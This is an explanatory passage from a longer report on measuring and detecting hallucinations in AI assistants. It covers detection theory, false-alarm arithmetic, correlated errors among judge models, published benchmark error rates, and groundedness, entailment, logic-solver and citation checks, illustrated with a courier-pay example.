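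*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found larger gains from verification in logic and mathematics than in tasks that depend on recalling facts. A checker can redo a calculation, but it can't work out a date it doesn't know. The study also found that verifiers tend to accept solutions that resemble their own, and it recommends a verifier that differs from the model that wrote the answer.

Verification is also harder when nobody has supplied a standard. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that most research on the gap compares writing a solution with checking it against a given standard. When a model has to list the acceptable answers itself, it tends to leave some out, and a reviewer has trouble noticing what is missing. The delivery firm can easily check "half pay" against the article, but it would be much riskier to have a model list everything the assistant may properly say about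 pay and then enforce that list.

### What a detector can learn from correct examples

When a team has no document that settles each question, a detector trained on true statements usually cannot be made reliable, even with unlimited data and computing power. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove this in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

They set the problem up as a game. There is a list of possible worlds, one of which is real, and each is defined by the statements that are true in it. The detector receives the statements that are true in the real world one at a time and eventually sees all of them. It can look up what is true in each possible world and test which statements the model would produce, but nobody tells it which world is real. After each statement, it guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if, from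 some point on, its guess is always right.

For example, suppose a firm pays couriers either for waits of any length or only up to some number of minutes, and a model's output states that every wait is paid. The detector is given only true examples of paid waits, of 5 minutes, 12 minutes and so on up to 40, which can never show that a 41-minute wait is unpaid. If the detector classifies the model as sound, it will be wrong when the limit is 40 minutes, but if it keeps flagging a possible limit, it will be wrong when there is none.

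Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when a learner could work out from true statements alone which world is real. This is an old problem called language identification, and earlier work by Dana Angluin had shown that very few collections allow it. (The paper's own example, the multiples of each whole number, is not one of the hard cases, although the paper says it is. The smallest number ever to appear identifies the set.)

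The result changes if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, because it can then test whether the model would produce any of them. A model that hallucinates will eventually match a statement on the list, while a sound model never will. This works for every countable collection of worlds.

The positive result guarantees detection only "sooner or later", with no time limit, and only if every label is correct. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. Their detector also classifies a whole model, while a blocking check has to classify a single reply. Still, the proof supports the idea that a firm training a check should keep its assistant's wrong replies and have someone label them, since good replies alone can't show where the boundary between right and wrong lies.

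A team can also accept less than eventual certainty. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats detection as a statistical hypothesis test, which allows some false alarms and some misses. How serious these errors are depends heavily on how rare the faults are.

### Why most alarms can be false

The check in the earlier worked example caught 80% of faulty replies and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones, in a batch where one reply in ten was faulty. If only 3% of 10,000 replies are faulty, the same check catches 240 of the 300 faulty replies and misses 60. It also flags 485 of the 9,700 sound replies. Only 240 of the 725 flagged replies are therefore faulty, a precision of 33%.

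| Faulty share of 10,000 replies | Caught | Missed | Sound replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 3% | 240 | 60 | 485 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 10 | about 498 | about 7% |

Precision falls because there are fewer faults to find and slightly more sound replies to flag by mistake. A firm that switches to a better model may therefore find that its old check now raises mostly false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real at a fault rate of 0.5%, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.4%.

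A check with low precision can still be useful. When 3% of replies are faulty, the check cuts the faulty share of those that reach couriers to about 0.6%. It blocks roughly two sound replies for each fault it stops. That seems a small loss if the fault is a leaked phone number, and a large one if it is a slightly wrong opening time. When only 0.5% of replies are faulty, the check blocks about twelve sound replies for each fault it stops. The firm can block fewer sound replies by sending flagged replies to a second, slower check instead of blocking them, if couriers can wait.

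### What happens when a team adds more checks

If a team blocks every reply that any check flags, one false alarm is enough to block a sound reply. Five independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of sound replies would together block 22.6% of them (1 − 0.95⁵). To keep the total at 5%, each check could wrongly flag only about 1%.

Requiring at least two of the five checks to flag an output would reduce the false alarms to 2.3%, but this makes sense only if the checks look for the same fault. A phone-number filter and a scope check look for different faults, and the firm would not want to release a customer's number just because the scope check found nothing wrong.

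The benefit of using several checks for the same fault depends on whether they miss the same replies. If two checks each miss 20% of faults independently, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% get past both, and the second check adds no protection. Of the 300 faulty replies above, 12 would reach couriers in the first case and 60 in the second.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models, most of them through their answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did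 accurate models from different companies. A team that buys its checker from another leading supplier therefore gains less independence than it might hope.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, which graded the other models by comparing their answers with the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when those answers matched their own.

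Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a task close to a groundedness check. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer and calculated how strongly the judges' errors correlated, on a scale where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that two judges err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of effective independent votes:

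effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of the answers counted as wrong on those 51 may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed. If the misses of two of the delivery firm's checks correlated at 0.39, about 10% of faults would get past both, instead of 4%.

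Larger panels do not solve the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges still amounted to about two effective votes on tasks of the same kind. Replacing one or two of the strongest judges in a small panel with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A different type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges and cheaper models built for making decisions also made correlated errors.

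The amount of overlap varies with the task, even for models from the same developers. The forecasting errors of a Claude and a Gemini model correlated at 0.74 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), but the figure for Claude and Gemini was 0.12 in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 other tasks. A team's own count is therefore a better guide than a published correlation. The delivery firm can run both checks on 300 labelled faulty replies and see whether the number that both miss is closer to 12 or to 60.

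## Measured error rates of current models and public assistants

The share of a check's alarms that are real depends on how often the model is wrong. Published error rates from the past year range from zero to 85%, mainly because testers set different tasks and count errors differently.

### One company's figure for its own model

OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra when it launched the model in September 2026, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures come from an internal benchmark and appear in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the listed rate for Astra dropped to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% by the next evening. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending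 on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That explanation is reasonable, but a few points is a large variation for a rate of 4.2%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on how it tested the model, describes one hallucination test, which is apparently the source of the figure. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error, and checked whether the new model's response contained any error. OpenAI warns that such conversations are unusually error-prone, so the rate in everyday use should be much lower. The selection may also exaggerate the improvement, because older models had already failed in these conversations. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the card doesn't even give the number of test items.

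### Recalling facts, with credit for declining

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that doesn't reward guessing. It contains factual questions about business, law, health, software engineering and other subjects. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't lower it. Wrong answers carry the same one-point penalty as in the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

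Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current table, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and 79% of its answers correct. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and partially answered or refused the remaining 9% or so.

The "hallucination rate" column in the same table is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model did not get right. It gives the share of those that the model answered wrongly rather than declined. For Fable 5.2, that is about 12 of every 21, or a little over half. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%, so they declined nearly all the questions they did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. It probably answers far fewer questions correctly than the others, but a model can get a low rate by declining often.

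A team's choice between such models depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If the score subtracted three points for each wrong answer instead of one, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. A hypothetical model that answered only 50% of questions correctly and 2% wrongly would score 44. The delivery firm might prefer that model for questions about pay, because referring a courier to a person does less harm than promising the wrong amount.

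Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. In a later version of the firm's table, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the 67 comes from a harder test. Scores on the published and secret questions differ by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models, so developers do not seem to have gained much by training on the published ones.

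Claude's scores are labeled "Default Fallback" because Anthropic's safeguards can pass a request to a different model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers of Fable 5, an earlier release, could not easily tell whether they were getting that model or a lesser one under the same name. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A company whose questions often trigger the safeguards may therefore get a different error rate from the one in the table.

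### Staying within a supplied document

A company's assistant usually answers from documents, so its faithfulness to them matters more than its recall. Vectara, which sells document-search software, tests this by giving models articles to summarise and using a classifier to mark whether each summary contains anything the article does not support. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), written partly by Vectara staff, reports that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text they are given. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, or answering from retrieved documents.) The paper also examines the classifier's mistakes, which directly affect the published error rates.

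Vectara assembled a larger and harder set of documents for its newer leaderboard. It calculates a model's hallucination rate only on the articles the model summarised, and separately reports how many it summarised. Without that count, a model could look faithful by refusing the difficult articles.

Google's FACTS suite includes a similar test, in which judge models check whether a long document supports a whole answer. Google's model ranked first when the suite launched, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* advises scepticism when "the referee is also a competitor". The article credits Google with using outside data, keeping part of the test private and accepting models from other companies. These precautions make it harder to tune a model to the questions, but Google still chose what to measure.

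Some models can almost eliminate errors on a narrow task. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* measures how often models avoid inventing evidence when asked for a figure that a long document does not contain. In the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 succeeded every time, GPT-5.5 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 81.4% of the time. The entry for Fable 5 is marked "agentic", so it may have worked under different conditions from the rest.

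A model with a perfect score on the 204 questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. The test also covers only one way of being unfaithful, so a model could pass it and still misreport "half pay" in the courier's help article as "full pay".

### Long answers with citations

The highest rates come from a benchmark that requires long answers over several turns, with a source for every factual claim. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and generated two follow-up questions in each conversation. For every topic except programming, a judge model split the answers into individual claims, looked up the cited sources and read them in full where it could, including PDFs.

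A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference is wrong or does not exist, or if the source does not support it. In one example, a model cited a real paper about the SimpleQA benchmark and stated that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper emphasises that the answers should not change over time, so checking only that the paper existed would not have caught the error.

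Web search lowered the average error rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. The small GPT-5-nano, without search, had a rate of 85.1%. These models date from 2025, and their successors probably do better, since newer and larger models within each family had lower rates. The effect of search is more likely to last than the exact numbers. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims, and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's, still had no support in the source they cited. This was partly because the models could find PDF papers but could not open them.

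Some error rates were slightly higher with search. Opus's rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on programming questions, and GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal questions.

On tasks that required citations, the rate also rose as conversations continued, because each answer built on the previous ones. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. In programming, the rate fell because the questions narrowed from building something to fixing one function. A team whose check blocks replies therefore has reason to remove a rejected reply from the conversation history as well as from the screen, since the model may otherwise repeat it.

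Fan and colleagues also asked the models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. The models were more likely to decline to answer when an artwork or paper did not exist than when it was real but little known. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess.

The reported rates may be less precise than their decimals suggest. The judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The comparison used only ten answers, all about research papers.

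### Why the rates differ so much

| Test | Model | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALC-Bench | GPT-5.5 | Inventing evidence for a figure that the document lacks | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's internal benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Apparently, any factual error in a response | 4.2% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | A wrong answer, as a share of all questions | about 12% |
| HalluHard, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | A bad or unsupportive citation for a claim | 30.2% |
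| HalluHard, without search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same | 60.0% |

Error rates vary partly because some tests are harder than others. Benchmark builders discard questions that models have learned to answer, so useful benchmarks tend to have high error rates. The rates also vary because tests define "hallucination" differently. Many of the claims that HalluHard rejects may be true but unsupported by the source the model cited. A strict tester would count the citation as an error, but a user who only needs a correct answer would not mind.

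Error rates also depend on whether they count claims or whole replies. If 2% of claims are wrong and a reply contains five of them, about 10% of replies contain an error, assuming that the errors are independent. If 30% of claims are wrong, about 83% of replies do. HalluHard counts claims in three subjects and whole responses in programming, then averages the four. A stricter legal benchmark, run by Artificial Analysis, gives no credit to work that contains one material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion, which is closer to how a client would judge a contract.

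### Audits of public assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest audit of how public AI assistants answer ordinary questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

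The 20% figure is closer than the headline 45% to what most people mean by an assistant being wrong. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. All four companies have since replaced their models, so the figures are out of date. The study's design is still worth copying because the people who marked the answers knew the stories.

An audit of this kind tests finished chat products. A company that builds its own product usually connects to the model through an API, an interface that lets other software send text to the model directly. The chat product may come with instructions, web search and filters that API customers get only if they ask for them. For some tests of whether Astra misleads users, OpenAI left out the standard instructions that all its own products carry to prevent this, according to its system card. A delivery firm that uses Astra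 through the API would presumably have to write its own instructions.

A public chatbot can make more or fewer errors than another product built on the same model. OpenAI notes that it ran its launch tests in a research environment or through the API, so results may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. A team therefore cannot assume that its own product will have the chatbot's error rate. It has to test the product with its own instructions and documents, through the same interface that its customers' questions will use.

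### Succeeding once and failing the next time

Most benchmark scores describe a single attempt at each task, while a company's assistant is asked the same question hundreds of times. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) uses pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds at a task on all of *k* runs. If each run succeeded independently with probability *p*, pass^k would be *p* to the power *k*, so an assistant that is right 90% of the time would get the same question right ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

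In Gupta's travel-booking tasks, a system using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 87.5% of single runs but completed only 75.0% of tasks on both of two runs. The model is now old and there were only a handful of tasks, so these figures are more useful as an example of measuring consistency across runs than as an estimate of its rate. Gupta also cites an earlier benchmark, τ-bench, on which systems that succeeded 60% of the time could be consistent over several trials on only 25% of tasks.

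Developers more often publish the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in several attempts. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reconstruct how a program works from its compiled form, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The four-attempt figure is useful to an engineer who can recognise the successful attempt and discard the others, but a customer sees only one reply.

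The share of tasks that Astra solves on all four attempts is unpublished, but the two published figures limit what it can be. If all the tasks were equally hard, the share would be 0.88⁴, or about 60%. Some tasks are harder than others, which raises the share, but it cannot exceed about 75% if the attempts at each task are independent. In that case, Astra would fail at least once in four attempts on about a quarter of the tasks or more, even though it solves 99.2% of them at least once.

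How a team should respond to errors depends on whether they recur on the same questions. Suppose the courier's assistant is right 88% of the time. If it always fails on the same 12% of questions, generating another reply won't help, and the firm should look for a gap in its documents. If it fails occasionally on every question, a second attempt will often be right, but the firm needs a check to know when to make one. The firm can tell the two cases apart by running each test question ten times, but not by running a test set once, however large the set is.

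### What a benchmark cannot tell a team about its own product

Error rates depend a lot on the subject. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested four small open models on 50 questions in each of three domains and found that the hallucination rate was 37 times as high in one domain as in another. Larger models vary less, but the differences are still substantial. In HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 without search had a hallucination rate of 44.8% on legal questions and 85.6% on medical guidelines. No public benchmark covers the delivery firm's rules or the way its couriers describe a closed restaurant.

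OpenAI also reports each score as the maximum at any level of reasoning effort (how long the model works before it replies), while a company may choose a lower level to save time and money. In the legal part of HalluHard, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Turning reasoning on at the low setting cut the rate by 17.6 percentage points, while going from low to high cut it by only 3.1 more. Fan and colleagues observe that models that reason more write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

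A benchmark also tests the model alone, or with tools the tester chose. It doesn't measure whether the firm's search step finds the right article, whether the article is up to date, or how much harm a particular mistake does. It covers at most two of the three faults in the courier's reply, because a model with a perfect score for factual accuracy can still give out a customer's phone number.

A firm can estimate its product's error rate by labelling a random sample of the product's own replies, which takes a little more effort than reading a leaderboard. If it labels 300 replies and finds nine faulty, its best estimate is 3%, and the true rate probably lies between about 1.5% and 5.5%. The check described earlier catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound replies, so across that range between 20% and 48% of its alarms would be real. Labelling more replies would narrow both ranges.

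## Tests of checks against reference documents

If an AI assistant answers from documents, the most direct way to catch its errors is to compare each reply with those documents. This comparison should have caught the errors that led Air Canada and the German beauty clinic to lose their cases.

### From a reply to a groundedness score

Suppose the courier reports that a restaurant is closed and asks what he will earn. The software retrieves the help article, and the model writes, "Mark the job as 'restaurant closed' in the app and you will get full pay on Friday." (The wording is invented.) A second model splits this reply into claims short enough to be either right or wrong, and the check tests each one against the article.

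| Claim | What the article contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The courier should mark the job as "restaurant closed" | The same instruction | Supported |
| If the restaurant is closed, the courier gets full pay | Half pay | Contradicted |
| The money arrives on Friday | Nothing about paydays | Not addressed |

The groundedness score is the share of claims that are supported, here one in three. The open-source toolkit RAGAS calculates its "faithfulness" score this way, according to *GSAR* (2026). Some teams accept claims like the one about Friday. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, lets customers choose whether its check flags unsupported claims or only contradictions, as Biswas and Vernier explain in *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*.

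Each claim has to keep its conditions after the split. Without "if the restaurant is closed", the second claim becomes "the courier gets full pay", which a passage about completed deliveries would support.

Checking whole sentences is simpler than checking each claim separately, but it can miss an unsupported claim. OpenAI's example check scores each sentence, and its prompt includes a sample case in which a customer wants to return a shirt. The assistant replies that the customer can have a full refund because the shirt was ordered in the last 30 days. The sample case marks this sentence as accurate and cites the 30-day rule, but neither the conversation nor the policy gives the order date. Splitting the sentence would have separated the rule, which the policy supports, from the claim about the order date, which the assistant apparently made up.

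An average can also hide a serious error in a long reply. If the courier's reply had nine supported claims besides "full pay", it would score 0.9. The method in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) avoids this by flagging the whole answer if it finds with high confidence that the source contradicts even one claim.

The score is also easy to raise without improving the reply. If the firm's software deleted everything but the first claim, the courier's reply would score 100% but no longer tell him what he earns. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three ways of repairing 916 flagged answers. Deleting the suspect claims reduced hallucination the most, while rewriting them kept the most content. Because deleting more improves the score, the paper recommends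 having people judge whether the repaired answers are still useful.

### Small models that compare texts

The cheapest way to test a claim is to measure text similarity. An embedding model converts the reply and the reference passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and software measures how close the two lists are. This method has the same weakness as in software tests, because it rates "full pay" and "half pay" as very similar.

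Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, set each check's threshold so that it caught about 95% of faulty answers, then counted the false alarms. There were none when the faulty answers were answers taken from other questions. On a benchmark of subtler errors written by ChatGPT, the embedding models also flagged every sound answer. At a threshold that caught only 67% of the faulty answers, they still flagged about 78% of the sound ones. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, caught the same share of faulty answers but flagged only 7% of the sound ones. A similarity check can still serve as a cheap first stage before a better check, as it does at DoorDash.

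An entailment classifier is a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In principle it can tell "half" from "full". In Sinha's test, a pair of general-purpose entailment models caught 93% of the faulty answers with 57% false alarms. That was better than the similarity check, but still far too many false alarms for a check that blocks answers. MiniCheck and Vectara's HHEM are small models built to check text against a source. Word-level detectors such as LettuceDetect mark the unsupported words, so a reviewer would see "full" highlighted rather than a warning on the whole reply.

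Much of the evidence on these tools comes from RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers in which people marked the unsupported words. Its test set has 2,700 answers, of which 34.9% are faulty. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random faulty answer as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

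*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested several detectors on those 2,700 answers. The larger version of LettuceDetect scored 0.864 and took 81 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre chip. MiniCheck scored 0.663. Kovács and Recski created LettuceDetect, so they have an interest in the result. LettuceDetect was also trained on other answers from the same collection. *Grounding Probes* seems to have tested MiniCheck on whole answers instead of single claims, which may have disadvantaged it.

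In the paper's own method, a language model reads the passage and the answer without generating any text. A simple classifier then uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the passage supports the answer. This method scored up to 0.894, and averaging its result with LettuceDetect's raised the score to 0.924. The combination takes at least 198 milliseconds, which is short enough for a blocking check. Prompting the same models for a verdict scored much lower, from 0.418 to 0.728, but Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt and did not tune it.

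The six models that wrote RAGTruth's answers all date from 2023. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo made the fewest errors, with unsupported content in about 10% of their answers, but their errors were the hardest to detect. LettuceDetect's score fell to 0.767 on GPT-4's answers and 0.731 on GPT-3.5-turbo's, and the combination's fell to 0.872 and 0.858. Sinha suggests that this is because better models make errors that stay closer to the source. If he is right, a current model's rare mistakes may be harder to detect than the ones in these tests.

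Checkers trained on ordinary prose can fail completely on other material. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, tested several on 2,015 answers to programming requests, about half of which contained a planted error. MiniCheck caught nearly all the faulty answers, but its precision was only 50%, so it must have flagged nearly all the sound ones too. HHEM caught 86% of the faulty answers, also with 50% precision, which implies that it flagged about 87% of the sound ones. Flagging 86% of answers at random would have worked as well. New code contains lines that appear in no document, and the large judge models in the test often marked such lines as unsupported instead of checking whether they followed from the request.

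A new version of LettuceDetect, trained on this kind of material, did much better. Its F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate into one number, was 0.835, compared with 0.67 for both MiniCheck and flagging everything. However, the same process produced the errors in its training data and in the test, so its advantage may be smaller on errors that models make naturally.

### A large model as the checker

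Biswas and Vernier used GPT-4o for this check. Their prompt tells the model to list every disagreement between the passage and the reply, with a quotation from each. If the two quotations agree, the model can drop the item. The prompt calls the passage "expert advice" and the reply a "candidate answer" so that the model treats the passage as the authority. A smaller model then puts the findings into a fixed format.

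They compared this prompt with one written for Lynx, a small open checking model, on RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and catch rates and the percentage of answers that were faulty (34.9%).

| Check | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx with its own prompt | 86.1% | about 26% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o with Lynx's prompt | 68.1% | about 4% | 90.5% |
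| GPT-4o with Datadog's prompt | 83.3% | about 12% | 78.8% |

GPT-4o is an old model, but the difference between the last two rows comes entirely from the prompt. Datadog's prompt catches more faults but raises three times as many false alarms. If only 3% of the delivery firm's replies were faulty and these rates carried over, about 18% of the alarms would be real with Datadog's prompt and about 35% with Lynx's. Datadog uses its check for monitoring, where a false alarm does relatively little harm. If the firm used a check to block replies, it might well prefer Lynx's prompt, which misses more faults but raises fewer false alarms.

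Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, on the same collection. Without special training, it had an AUROC of 0.888 on answers to questions and 0.820 on summaries, while Qwen3-4B, a much smaller open model, had 0.761 and 0.642. After training on RAGTruth's labelled examples, Qwen3-4B reached 0.935 and 0.918, higher than GPT-5.4-mini on both tasks.

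A firm that keeps and labels its assistant's wrong replies might therefore get a better checker from a small model than from a large one, and it would probably be cheaper to run. But the examples have to resemble the firm's own traffic. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their classifier on RAGTruth and tested it on a different benchmark. It still did well on question answering, scoring 0.837 to 0.943, but scored only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries.

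### Wrong passages and combined rules

These checks assume that the retrieved passage is correct and relevant. If a help article is outdated, the check will approve outdated answers. The check can also approve a wrong answer when the search step returns an up-to-date article on the wrong topic. For example, if the search returns an article about orders cancelled by customers, for which couriers get full pay, the check will approve "full pay" as the answer to a question about a different situation.

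A partial remedy is to test whether the passages can answer the question before the model writes its answer. Parchiev and colleagues tried this on a system that answers questions about a user's past conversations. They added one check for whether the retrieved notes were sufficient and another for whether the answer followed from them. With GPT-5.4-mini running both checks, the share of unfaithful answers fell from 20.2% to 9.8%, and the accuracy of the answers the system gave rose from 62.4% to 79.3%.

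The system also declined 35.9% of the questions, which the accuracy figure leaves out. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 38 to 13, but correct answers also fell, from 62 to 51. A firm with staff to take over the declined questions would probably accept this trade-off, but a courier with no open support line might not. The first check also can't help him if the passage about cancelled orders looks like a complete answer to his question.

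Some claims follow only from several passages together. Suppose one article says couriers get half pay when a restaurant is closed, and another doubles all fees on public holidays. A courier who finds the restaurant closed on a holiday would earn the normal full fee, but neither article alone supports that. A check that compares a claim with one passage at a time, as Sinha's similarity check did, could flag the correct answer. Kovács and colleagues met this problem in code, where an answer may use a function defined in a different file. They had to add those definitions to the evidence so that a checker could distinguish real functions from invented ones.

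### Translating the policy into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a check designed for rules that interact. A language model first translates the policy into formal logic, and people can inspect and correct the result. For the courier, one rule would be "if the restaurant is closed, pay equals half the fee". When the assistant replies, three language models separately translate the reply into a premise (the restaurant is closed) and a conclusion (pay equals the full fee). A solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, then compares the translations with the policy.

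The solver labels a claim valid if it must be true under the policy and invalid if it cannot be true. It uses a separate label for a claim that could be true or false depending on unstated facts. By default, the check also reports a claim as ambiguous if the three translations disagree.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) illustrates the method with a park whose prices involve discounts, prepaid credit and tax. A chatbot tells a pensioner that $35.40 is not enough to get in during the low season. The solver found that it can be enough, because buying $15 of credit for $9 brings the total to about $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

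The paper, mostly by Amazon's own researchers, also includes a test on about 1,700 statements, of which 1,131 were valid and 558 were not.

| Checker | Invalid statements approved | Valid statements approved |
|---|---|---|
| AWS check, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| AWS check, single translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 6.3% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% |

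The AWS check let through the fewest errors, but it failed to approve 85% of the correct statements. An and colleagues emphasise a measure they call soundness, which is 100% minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. The check made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, for a soundness of 99.4%. A check that never approved anything would score 100%. The AWS check classified 42.4% of statements correctly.

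AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" for the product, both in its launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The launch notice specifies accuracy "at detecting correct responses", which was the check's weak point in this test. The figure may come from easier conditions, such as a policy that experts had already corrected, but a buyer should find out which measure it refers to.

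The low approval rate matters less if the firm still releases some of the replies that the check doesn't approve. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only returns findings, and the customer's software controls what happens next. The delivery firm could release valid replies, block invalid ones and send the rest to a judge model.

According to the documentation, the check also works only in English, needs the complete reply and adds a delay that grows with the number of variables in the policy. AWS charges for every request, whatever the result. The check ignores anything the policy has no variable for. In AWS's example, a student uses a forged doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The claim could pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

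### Citations

Many assistants cite a source for each claim so that users can check it. A team then has to find out whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether every claim that needs a source has one. For example, a reply might make ten claims and cite a real document for each of four, but only three of those documents support the claims they are cited for. All the reply's citations are then real and 75% are accurate, but only 30% of its claims have a source that supports them.

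The easiest thing to check is whether a cited source exists, because software can look it up in a catalogue or database. Such a lookup would have caught the invented cases in court filings, but not a real source that fails to support the claim. In the test by Fan and colleagues described earlier, sources that didn't support the claim were the main fault left in Claude Opus 4.5's citations on research questions once it could search the web. Checking that every claim that needs a citation has one is harder to automate, because software can count the sentences without a citation, but deciding which of them need one takes judgment.

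To check support, a team can run any of the claim tests above on the cited document alone. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, tried to detect bad citations from inside the model that writes them. In most language models, components called attention layers carry information over from the supplied documents, while feed-forward layers add what the model learned in training. At the moment the model writes a citation number, FACTUM measures four things:

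- how closely the model's internal state matches the documents it is attending to
- how much attention goes to the very first token, which seems to help the model combine information
- how strongly the feed-forward layers change the model's state
- whether the two kinds of layer push that state in the same direction

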